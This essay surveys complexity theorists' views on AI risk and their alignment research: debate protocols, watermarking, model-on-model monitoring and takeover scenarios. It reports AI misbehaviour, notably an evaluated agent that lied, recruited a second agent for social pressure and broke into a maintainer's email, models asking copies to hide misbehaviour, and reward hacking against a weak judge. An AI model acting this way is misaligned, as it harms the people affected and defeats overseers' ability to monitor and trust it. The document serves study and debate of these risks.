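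Aaronson wanted safety research that mainstream scientists would find correct, original and interesting, because research communities that broke away from the rest of science tended to have a poor record. Kokotajlo objected that the Orthodox would love mainstream science to join in, but he doubted it could change quickly enough.

Aaronson considered winning broad public support for an AI policy "something close to a deontological imperative", meaning a duty that doesn't depend on the consequences. Kokotajlo expected the public to defer to experts, as it does about vaccines, and thought the public could influence AI companies only slowly. He asked whether Aaronson would still favour outreach if it would probably doom the world. Aaronson conceded that safety experts should then act without public support, but said that if he ever thought he was in that position, he would first remind himself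 about 500 times that his judgement was unreliable.

The same distrust made him fear a "pivotal act", a drastic step to stop anyone from ever building a misaligned AI, such as using an aligned AI to run worldwide surveillance. He thought such an act might cause the calamity it was meant to prevent. Kokotajlo said the Orthodox shared this fear but expected someone to build a misaligned AI if nobody acted. Even so, Kokotajlo wanted to drop the term, partly because it encouraged people to make AI more powerful and tell themselves they would use it for good.

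Aaronson's last contrast was about premise 5. He wrote that pure intelligence has limits in AI, as it does in high school, and that even a hostile AI would need stable power, robust connections to the physical world and probably human allies before it posed much of an existential threat. Kokotajlo said nobody denied that an AI needs power and equipment, but he thought a smart one could get them fairly easily by pretending to be harmless and then using persuasion or hacking. Aaronson expected enormous bottlenecks at this step. Kosoy, the alignment researcher who had also criticised Barak and Edelman, objected that charisma is a form of intelligence too, and that an AI might combine the talents of a brilliant scientist, politician and general. This answers the high school comparison well, but even a very persuasive AI would need time to get power stations and factories built.

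Little of Aaronson's position came from his own field. When a commenter asked whether complexity theory had led him to expect a slow trainwreck, he answered, "Not really, no." He thought it would be extraordinary if anyone could forecast the whole future of civilisation from a single technological advance, and he knew of no case where someone had.

### Objections to the labels

Several readers disliked the religious labels "Orthodox" and "Reform." One found them aggressive and said they divided groups that belonged together, because many people who worried about misaligned superintelligence did not think humanity was doomed. Others thought the labels would create factions in what should be a dispute about facts and predictions. One reader who scored their own views was Reform on five points, Orthodox on two and neither on one, which suggests that a person's position on one of the eight disagreements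 doesn't reliably predict their position on the others.

A more serious criticism was that the Reform branch had abandoned the two claims that made Yudkowsky's theory distinctive: that AI would probably improve itself explosively, and that a failure of alignment would quickly kill everyone. Without them, the critic argued, AI was just one of many hard-to-predict risks. Aaronson largely agreed with that description, and later called AI "one more ingredient" in a stew of worries. He still put the chance of human extinction within a century at one in six or more, and thought that if it happened, AI would more likely than not have played a role.

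### What would have changed Aaronson's mind

In April 2023, Filan asked Aaronson what could move him closer to Yudkowsky's view. Aaronson said the first thing would be an AI deceiving people for some purpose of its own, copying itself over the internet or covering its tracks. He expected AIs to learn deception gradually, like other skills, so people would see clumsy attempts before successful ones. GPT could already try to deceive when told to. When asked for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, it wrote code with a condition called "not five" that was true when the number was five. Aaronson thought this made it about as good at deception as a preschooler.

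He would also worry more if there were a test of intelligence on which people could mark answers that no human could have produced, and if they agreed in advance that scores above a certain level meant danger. He suggested unsolved mathematical problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians can recognise a proof that they couldn't find. Computers had been superhuman at chess for a quarter of a century without becoming dangerous, but he thought mathematical ability might be a better warning sign. He also suggested tests of hacking or deception. If the trend in scores showed that a larger model would reach the dangerous level, he would have an argument for halting AI development immediately that he could explain to any government.

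Aaronson admitted that an AI might instead become dangerous in one sudden jump. He thought people could do little about this, because they would not halt a technology without a reason they could understand. He may have been right about the politics, but that does not make a sudden jump less likely.

Aaronson would worry less if AI spread through daily life and grew more powerful but remained a set of tools that plotted against people no more than Microsoft Excel does. He noted that this would not reassure Yudkowsky, because the tools might only be pretending to be harmless. Aaronson wanted evidence of such pretence before he would worry more about it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalled that sceptics had once expected warning signs such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites.

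### Does intelligence improve an AI's goals?

*Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023) gives what Aaronson called an emotional answer to friends who kept asking why he was not more afraid. Fearing an alien mind because it was clever reminded him of the bullies who had tormented him at school. If there were a war with such a mind, he did not yet know whose side he would be on. He had shown a similar sympathy for intelligent machines in 2008.

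Aaronson also argued against premise 4. Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal is known as the orthogonality thesis, because orthogonal lines are at right angles. Aaronson accepted that a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips could exist, but thought it would take effort to separate intelligence and goals that much. He called his own view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He argued that education had improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and had helped to end slavery and emancipate women. He also treated the Second World War as a test of the orthogonality thesis, arguing that the more moral side had attracted better scientists and won.

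World War II is weak evidence for Aaronson's view. One commenter pointed out that the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against the Nazis and was among the biggest winners, while Stalin was purging intellectuals. Yudkowsky made the more general objection that all of Aaronson's evidence came from humans, who share many emotions and desires. A very different mind might reflect on its values just as carefully and settle on different ones.

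Aaronson replied that his claim was only about the minds people were likely to build. He expected these minds to resemble GPT, and to learn about the world and about what they ought to do "as part of the same package". He admitted he was not especially confident. The human analogies lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would destroy the world, but only to the point where he could not say whether it was larger or smaller than the chance that AI would save it.

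He gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. This is compatible with his earlier figure of one in six, which covered extinction from any cause. He expected AI to be involved in any catastrophe because it would be involved in everything, but he thought survivors might still disagree about how much it had mattered. He gave a similar or higher probability to AI playing a central role in saving humanity, so he favoured continuing AI research "with extreme caution".

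In the comments, Barak doubted that an AI could pretend to be friendly until it took over. Image classifiers still made embarrassing mistakes after a decade of training on huge amounts of data, so he did not expect AIs to be anywhere near perfect at deception. But an AI would not have to deceive perfectly if people ignored or explained away the failures they noticed.

### Five worlds

The next month, Aaronson and Barak modeled *Five Worlds of AI* (2023) on Impagliazzo's 1995 description of five worlds that computer scientists might be living in, depending on the answers to P versus NP and the main open questions in cryptography. Only one of Impagliazzo's worlds is real, and people can't change which one. Aaronson and Barak's worlds depend partly on laws and human choices, so humanity could move from one to another.

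The worlds differ in whether AI progress soon stalls, whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form if it doesn't, and whether the result is good for people.

| World | What happens | Role of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Costs rise too fast or politics intervenes, and AI disappoints as nuclear power did | Not very important |
| Futurama | AI matters as much as the Industrial Revolution, remains a tool and does more good than harm | Spread access, test risky systems and thwart bad actors |
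| AI-Dystopia | Similar technology brings surveillance and mass unemployment, and enriches a tiny elite | Prevent this world through antitrust and open-science rules |
| Singularia | AIs improve themselves without human help and treat people kindly | Unnecessary, except perhaps to speed AI up |
| Paperclipalypse | Self-improving AIs are hostile or indifferent to people, who die out | Futile, short of a ban enforced by armies |

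A reader noticed that one group of people concerned about AI was trying to get Futurama instead of AI-Dystopia, while another was trying to get Singularia instead of Paperclipalypse. This helps explain why the groups want different policies. Giving more people access to advanced AI makes AI-Dystopia less likely, but it also lets more people build machines that could cause Paperclipalypse.

Aaronson and Barak gave no probabilities. They suggested that, however likely Paperclipalypse was, people might want to focus on the other worlds, because ordinary regulation could delay it by only a few years. This advice is questionable, since researchers might make good use of that time.

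Yudkowsky complained that they had made Paperclipalypse seem to require an AI with one strange goal. He thought an AI could have thousands of desires, 90% of them easy to satisfy, and still use up all nearby galaxies to satisfy the rest. Barak replied that this was still a very strong goal, and that most people would recoil from any aim that consumed even the Earth. He expected a superintelligence to be cautious, because it could not foresee the distant future and might later find other species useful. Such caution could give it a reason to keep some people alive, but it would not be a reason to leave them in charge.

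### Barak at OpenAI

Barak also taught AI safety that spring, in a three-hour lecture for his Harvard deep learning course. *Thoughts on AI safety* (2023), a write-up on his blog Windows on Theory, starts its list of risks with systems that don't work as intended, such as self-driving cars that crash. In later posts there, he compared GPT to a forklift and explained why he disliked metaphors for AI. He also proposed measuring intelligence by the amount of computation, much as people measure wealth in dollars. He acknowledged that money is an imperfect measure across countries and periods, but thought it worked within one place and time.

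By January 2025 he was working at OpenAI as well as Harvard. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he predicted that AI would reach "AGI level" (roughly human-level ability across most intellectual work) within two to four years, but that its economic effects would take much longer. Two years earlier, he and Edelman had written of AI surpassing people at programming and some of science within a few decades.

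He argued that the market would not make AI safe in time. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but the industry took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre by a factor of about 100. He also rejected the plan to build an AI scientist first and have it solve alignment. By the time such a scientist existed, companies would already be using powerful AI agents everywhere, and he did not think there was one brilliant idea for it to discover.

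Barak wanted AIs to follow detailed written rules and, where the rules were unclear, to do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. He did not want an AI to decide for itself that a benevolent dictatorship would be best for humanity. He accepted the drawback that such an AI would not overrule its chain of command on moral grounds. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, by contrast, trusted his own judgement in 1983 and dismissed what turned out to be a false warning of an American missile attack. In a later comment, Barak wrote that he was not an "intent alignment absolutist" and that AIs also needed good values, because no set of instructions could cover every case.

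Barak's boldest claim was that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are powerful too. He argued that defenders could likewise contain hostile AIs if the AIs on their side had much more computing power. This extends the alliance of people and AIs in his 2022 essay to superintelligent AIs. It has the weakness Christiano had pointed out, that the defenders' AIs might join the attackers. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Six Thoughts* agreed with most of the claims but thought Barak was focusing on the wrong danger, because misuse of AI through companies' services was only a tiny fraction of the risk.

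### Can AIs monitor one another?

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak wrote that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not quickly enough for the high-stakes work people were giving them. He was encouraged that researchers had not seen very significant scheming or collusion. He thought developers could therefore use models to monitor other models, even though human supervision was no longer reliable enough.

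Later that year, in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Barak called the typical failures of current models "bounded misalignment". A model might cheat at a task, or break common-sense rules to finish it, but it would not usually pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal. Barak wrote that a professor would be unwise to let a student supervise his twin brother's exam, but that developers regularly and successfully ask one copy of a model to check another. Ten monitors that each independently miss half of all violations would together miss only about one in a thousand, but adding more monitors would not help if they all colluded with the model they were watching.

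Kokotajlo replied that an AI could become an adversary while pursuing the goal it was given. An AI told to maximise profits might take power from its owners because power helped it make money. He thought such conflicts would become more common as companies gave AIs longer and more independent work. Another reader mentioned reports of models asking other copies to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Barak answered that people had detected these incidents, which showed that monitoring worked. That is partly fair, but detected incidents cannot show how many others went unnoticed. Barak agreed that his argument would fail if models developed lasting goals that stayed the same whether they were doing a task or monitoring one.

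Barak still found a sudden takeover implausible. In Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a single AI escapes and creates a virus. Barak considered *AI 2027*, in which each generation of AI helps to build a less trustworthy successor, much more realistic. He could not rule that scenario out, but thought it had become less likely and that warning signs would come first. Kokotajlo thought the scenario was "basically what's actually going to happen". According to Barak's blog, Kokotajlo spoke as a guest at the September 2026 session on recursive self-improvement in Barak's Harvard course.

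Barak also placed more emphasis on his opposition to putting any one party in charge. He opposed a general pause in AI development, which he considered impractical, and doubted that governments would use the time well. He worried that broad restrictions on access to advanced AI would leave a few companies or officials in control. In 2022 he had argued that AI would not take over by out-planning humanity. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he wrote that AI systems would become far more intelligent than people, and that people might be tempted to hand them control for economic or military advantage. He thought people could still refuse if they developed and used AI in ways that kept power distributed.

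## What has complexity theory contributed to AI safety?

Some theorists responded to the superintelligence argument with research, looking for parts of the alignment problem they could state precisely. The most influential is Paul Christiano, who argued with Barak and Edelman about deceptive AI in 2022. He helped invent the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback. He also helped invent debate, a method meant to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

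### Christiano's path and warning

As an undergraduate at MIT, Christiano co-wrote a well-known paper on computing the maximum flow through a network. He also worked with Aaronson on quantum money, a proposed currency that the laws of physics would stop anyone from copying. Aaronson (2025) counts Christiano among the great "discoveries" of his own career. Christiano then took a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley and moved into AI safety. At OpenAI he led alignment research and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

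Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described Paul Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. By November 2026 he was warning an audience in Toronto of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reported that he also saw meaningful risks within six to twelve months. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview, he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These two estimates are compatible because a system could have that power without using it.

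His reasons have more to do with how developers train AI than with complexity theory. RLHF rewards a model for scoring well, which is not the same as helping people. He gave the example of a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task. When the code's maintainer got in the way, the agent lied, used a second agent posing as a user to apply social pressure, and broke into the maintainer's email.

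Human ratings also become less useful as models improve, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. Debate is meant to solve this problem.

### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AIs to argue in front of a human judge. Both AIs answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

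Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday, and a human judges the debate. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to know about passports in advance, because each debater has a reason to point out what the other left out. After training, developers can use an AI's first answer without holding a debate. The method depends on a claim about people and machines that only experiments can test: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

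Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to estimate how much debate could expand the range of problems a judge can solve. They modeled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time. Alone, the program can solve only problems in P. If one AI gives it evidence to check, it can confirm "yes" answers to problems in NP. With two AIs arguing opposite sides, it can solve problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains all of NP, and theorists expect it to contain much harder problems too.

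A small game shows where the extra power comes from. Alice moves left or right, then Bob does, then Alice does again. The last two columns give the winner for each of the eight endings.

| Alice's opening | Bob's reply | Alice finishes left | Alice finishes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Left | Right | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| Right | Left | Alice wins | Alice wins |
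| Right | Right | Bob wins | Bob wins |

Alice can force a win by opening with left and then copying Bob's reply. The judge doesn't need to search the tree to learn this. The debaters play the game, perhaps left, right, right, and the judge looks up that one ending. If Alice couldn't force a win, Bob could beat every opening. With perfect play, one ending therefore shows whether Alice can force a win.

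A game of 100 moves, with two options at each move, has about 10³⁰ endings, but the judge checks only one. A single AI trying to prove that Alice can force a win might have to show her response to every possible sequence of Bob's 50 moves, about 10¹⁵ in all.

Debate can also settle counting problems. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven:

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes from 1 to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false.
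2. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice says it has one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
3. Bob disputes 13 to 16. Alice says there is one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16.
4. Bob disputes 15 and 16, and Alice has to say which of them is prime. She says 15, and the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5.

If her total is false, her claim about at least one half must also be false, so Bob can choose a half with a false claim each round. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, this takes about 100 rounds, and the judge again tests just one number.

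The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues described their complexity arguments as "analogies only" and did not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. In their modest experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. The debaters could not fake the pixels they revealed, and debate offers no help if a debater can lie about the evidence and nobody can check.

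### Debaters with limited time

Real debaters have limited computation, and a liar can exploit that. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 subclaims, and finding the false one would require breaking a code. Bob may know that the argument is wrong but be unable to say where, so he loses. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and debaters in early trials discovered the tactic without being told to use it.

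*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dealt with the problem by making Alice write out every step of her work. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the work has T steps, an honest debater needs only about T × log T steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. For example, a lawyer could help train a contract-drafting model by ruling on a few disputed sentences instead of reading every draft.

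People don't always give the same verdict on the same question, so another version of the protocol treats each human judgement as a probability. It requires that if each probability changes by at most one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" changes by at most K points. The number of human judgements then depends on K but not on T, but it can still be far too large to use. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one dispute takes about 20 million judgements even when K is 1, although the proof doesn't show that so many are necessary.

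Theorists had known since around 1990 that a single untrusted "prover", the role played here by an AI, could convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. That result requires the exact code of the computation, and nobody has the code for human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted that the theorem fails in general when a computation relies on a black box such as human judgement, but that competition between two provers can make up for the missing code. *How to Avoid Debate* returns to a single prover because two AIs may differ in ability and may both be untruthful.

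A major drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice has to write out an argument that a person could, with enough time, check from beginning to end. In the original game, debaters could focus on one disputed detail and leave the rest unwritten. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restored this shortcut by changing Bob's job. Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob only assigns each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, she has no reliable way to fault Bob's estimates, and Bob wins. He doesn't need much more computing power than she does.

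In this protocol, Bob can defeat some true arguments by being slightly pessimistic about every step. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent subclaims and Bob gives each a 99% probability, the conclusion's probability is only about 37%. The protocol therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions hold up when those probabilities shift slightly, such as a case for a program's correctness that relies on many overlapping tests. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, although it would make an AI less useful.

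The first preprint's main theorem contained an error in its definition of this stability condition. Three other theorists, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the mistake, fixed it and became co-authors.

Debate has also produced questions that interest complexity theorists for their own sake. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a circuit with about a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough. Twenty bits identify the gate that one debater disputes, and three give that gate's two inputs and its output. Proving that the judge must read at least log₂ n + 6 bits for some problem in NP, where n is the length of the input, would show that circuits for that problem need at least 8n gates. The best lower bound the researchers knew of was about 5n. One of them, Mario Szegedy, had helped to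 prove the PCP theorem, a famous result of the 1990s about checking a proof by reading only a few random bits of it.

### Experiments with people and AI judges

The strongest evidence that debate can improve training comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the stronger model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its rewards kept rising. When a critic argued against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers, which developers wouldn't have for the tasks that matter most, gave 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the peak without debate and the result from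 training on correct answers.

The gain in peak accuracy is small. Maintaining accuracy as training continues matters more, because without an answer key developers can't tell when to stop. But debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. The theorems assume a judge without such weaknesses.

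*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate helped human judges more reliably than AI judges. The researchers asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about obscure scientific and technological developments, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the range of chance.

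The starting figure was low partly because the researchers made sure that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Random guessing would score 50%, so people did only moderately better than chance after a debate. Carro and colleagues also reported that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

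Results for AI judges varied. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. This inconsistency is a problem for developers who want AI to do most of the judging because human time is expensive.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines the argument a developer would have to make to show that a system was safe. Besides a debate that reliably rewarded honesty, the developer would need evidence that training had made the system good at debating, that it would stay honest after release, and that occasional errors in its work would be acceptable. Christiano's deceptively aligned AI, which behaves well only until people rely on it, would not stay honest after release.

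### Explaining what a network does

In more recent research, Christiano tries to look inside the system instead of judging its answers. In the abstract of the talk *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) conjectured that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation.

The Alignment Research Center had earlier proposed a version of this idea for random logic circuits. In a reversible circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a typical random circuit, about a thousand of those would produce an output that also ends in ten zeros. A circuit where none did would be very surprising. The conjecture is that every such circuit has a short explanation that a fast program can check. Theorists don't expect all these circuits to have short proofs, so the conjecture allows the checker to accept a small share of ordinary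 circuits by mistake.

A similar explanation for a neural network might show why it never does something harmful, even on inputs nobody has tested. Christiano called finding such explanations one of the most important contributions mathematics could make to AI safety. His conjecture is a bet against the pessimistic view that a trained network's behaviour may have no explanation shorter than the network itself.

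### A watermark for generated text

When Aaronson joined OpenAI in 2022, he chose a more immediate problem, which was how to watermark the output of language models. He told Filan that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments that can show researchers when they are wrong, and that alignment had lacked both for decades. Language models now made experiments possible. He worked on watermarking because the models also let students cheat on homework and governments mass-produce propaganda.

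A language model produces text one token at a time. It gives each candidate token i a probability pᵢ, and the program normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. In Aaronson's scheme, a function with a secret key uses the preceding tokens to give each candidate a score rᵢ between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ). The scores look random to anyone without the key.

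Suppose the candidates are "large", with probability 0.8, and "big", with probability 0.2. The exponents are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5. If "large" scores 0.5 and "big" scores 0.9, the program compares 0.5^1.25, or about 0.42, with 0.9^5, or about 0.59, and picks "big". "Large" wins whenever the score of "big" is below the fourth root of the score of "large". The average of that fourth root over all scores from 0 to 1 is exactly 0.8, so "large" still appears 80% of the time and "big" 20%, as they would without the watermark.

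Someone with the key can still detect the watermark by recalculating the scores of the tokens in the text. "Big" is chosen only when its score is high, 0.83 on average, while "large" averages 0.56 when chosen. Over many choices like this one, the scores of the chosen tokens average about 0.61. Scores for text from any other source average 0.5, and over 400 choices their average would fall between 0.47 and 0.53 about 95% of the time. When the model is certain of the next token, the method adds no signal, so it works better on an essay than on a recited poem.

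The mathematics behind the watermark is sound, but a cheat can evade it by having another model reword the text. People who run an open-weight model themselves can also leave the watermark out. Cryptographers, including Shafi Goldwasser, have proved limits on what can be guaranteed by external filters, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs.

### Funding, workshops and estimates of risk

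By 2025, theorists who wanted to work on safety had more funding and more colleagues. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk given that October, Aaronson said that he had spent two years on leave at OpenAI and that a three-year grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving was now paying for a group at the University of Texas to apply theoretical computer science to alignment.

The British government's Alignment Project began in July 2025, with Goldwasser and another theorist, Andrea Lincoln, on its advisory board. The project listed computational complexity among the areas it wanted to fund, arguing that high confidence in alignment would require formal guarantees as well as experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the programme received more than 800 applications and chose 60 projects, with £27 million available in total,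 including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The projects ranged from mathematics to economics and cognitive science, so these numbers don't show how many theorists were interested. The institute later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

In June 2026, STOC, one of the field's two main annual conferences, held a workshop on trustworthy AI (STOC 2026). The organisers thought recent progress in generative AI had drawn little on their community's work. Their questions included how to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, how to recognise AI-generated content and how to align AI with the varied preferences of a whole society. A theorist could work on all of these questions without believing that AI might kill everyone.

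Theorists' research on safety is a poor measure of how worried they are. Aaronson worked on watermarking while he thought AI was unlikely to play a central role in human extinction. Christiano works on equally abstract mathematics and expects a much greater danger much sooner. A complexity theorist might study debate mainly because it could lead to better circuit lower bounds.

The people most committed to this research don't claim that its theorems make AI safe. In 2026 Irving and several colleagues founded Resolution, a nonprofit that wants to raise $100–150 million for alignment research combining theory and experiments. It hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees, which would show that unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably unlikely with enough training and data, under certain assumptions about the training process. Its founders are not trying to prove such guarantees for neural networks themselves,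 and they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. Christiano told Patel that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He said the hope is that AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. Resolution also plans to automate much of its research, but its founders are not confident that this will work in time.

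## Where does the rest of the field stand?

Aaronson, Barak, Fortnow and Gasarch account for much of the public record because they write blogs. Most other theorists seldom say in print what they think about superintelligence. A few senior figures have taken public positions in joint statements, interviews and books, and others have signed open letters. Some warn of a permanent loss of human control, some worry more about jobs or discrimination, and one doubts that "intelligence" has a precise meaning.

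### Andrew Yao's warnings

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award in 2000 for work on the theory of computation, is perhaps the most eminent theorist to warn repeatedly of extreme risk. In May 2024, he and 24 others, including the machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They argued that companies were racing to build systems that act on their own, and that people might irreversibly lose control of them. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. They also wanted governments to prepare rules that would take effect automatically if AI reached certain levels of ability.

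Yao has also taken part in meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him as a signatory of the statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. According to Fortune (2024), the Beijing statement asked developers not to build systems that could copy or improve themselves without human help, pursue power or mislead their makers. Yao was therefore asking for a ban on self-improvement, the process in premise 3, which many critics had expected computational complexity to prevent. A later statement that he signed, published in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, said that some AI systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

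These are group documents, so they show what Yao was willing to endorse but not which arguments persuaded him. His signature is good evidence that a leading complexity theorist takes the danger seriously, but not that complexity theory supports the warning.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written by several AI researchers for Noema, takes the opposite view. It argues that extinction caused by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, because such a system would first have to overcome many physical limits. It adds that people would have several chances to intervene along the way, and that they could do so by working on present problems, without making extinction a global priority.

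The reply partly answers the worry about a sudden takeover, but a checkpoint helps only if people notice they have reached it and are willing to stop. Yao's proposed bans would set out in advance what should make them stop. On this point the two sides agree more than they seem to, though they disagree about how likely anyone is to need the checkpoints.

### Harms that need no superintelligence

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a theorist at Brown University who began in algorithms and computational geometry, wants governments to focus on harms that AI already causes. While working at the White House, he helped write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which covers discrimination, privacy, unsafe systems, and people's right to an explanation and to a human alternative. In October 2023 he complained to *Politico* about a push to treat long-term risk as the only thing worth caring about.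 He asked how likely the predicted AI takeover was and what the predictions were based on.

Venkatasubramanian's research shows why present harms attract theorists. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb under which a hiring process looks suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. A firm that hires 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants fails this test, because the ratio is 60%. Deleting each applicant's sex from the records may not help, because a program might infer it from their school or hobbies. In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), Venkatasubramanian and four colleagues proved that a data set allows a disparity this large exactly when some program can predict the protected characteristic from the remaining data with a certain accuracy. An auditor can therefore check for the danger without seeing the firm's hiring program,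 but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI would try to take over the world.

The best argument for his priorities is that attention and legislative time are limited, and these harms already have victims. Volunteers who collected signatures for the 2023 statement on extinction risk wrote in TIME that the most common concern they heard was that the statement distracted from present harms. They also denied that it was an industry ploy, because most signatories were academics who did not work for industry.

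Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about catastrophic risks did not make participants less concerned about immediate ones. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about legislatures and research funders, which have fixed budgets and crowded schedules. The lack of a test for takeover risk doesn't show that the risk is small, and may be a reason to fund research on such a test.

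Vardi has worried for years about machines replacing human workers. At a scientific meeting in February 2016, he asked what people would do if machines could do almost any job, and whether the economy could adapt to unemployment above 50%. A life of leisure didn't appeal to him because he thought work was essential to human well-being. The usual objection is that earlier machines created jobs as well as destroying them. Vardi could answer that this will happen again only if people remain better than machines at something employers will pay for. His concern requires premise 1, that machines can match people across most intellectual work, but it doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a machine with hostile goals.

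Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award in 2007 for methods of checking that hardware and software behave correctly, fears that people will give up control voluntarily, which could happen even if every AI did what they asked. Li, Zheng and Cheng (2025), in *Dialogue with Turing Award winner*, report his warning that people who delegate decisions to AI out of laziness or convenience risk weakening their judgement, free will and responsibility. He compared students who let AI do their homework to athletes who let a machine run for them.

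Cryptographers tend to think about human opponents. Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, said at a security conference in April 2023 that criminals would use ChatGPT's fluent English to deceive people on a massive scale. A year earlier he had expected AI to help defenders more than attackers. Both opinions were mainly about how people would use AI, rather than whether an AI might pursue goals of its own.

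### Leslie Valiant on learning and danger

Leslie Valiant, a Harvard theorist and Turing Award winner, founded the mathematical theory of learning in the 1980s. In Harvard Gazette's *When we say ‘smart,’ what do we mean?* (2024), he called notions such as intelligence "almost like nonsense", because nobody can define them precisely and even psychologists disagree. In his book *The Importance of Being Educable* (2024), he proposed that what is special about people is their "educability", their capacity to absorb and apply knowledge. The physicist Sean Carroll, who interviewed him about the book, gave the example of a dog, which can learn by trial and error but not from reading.

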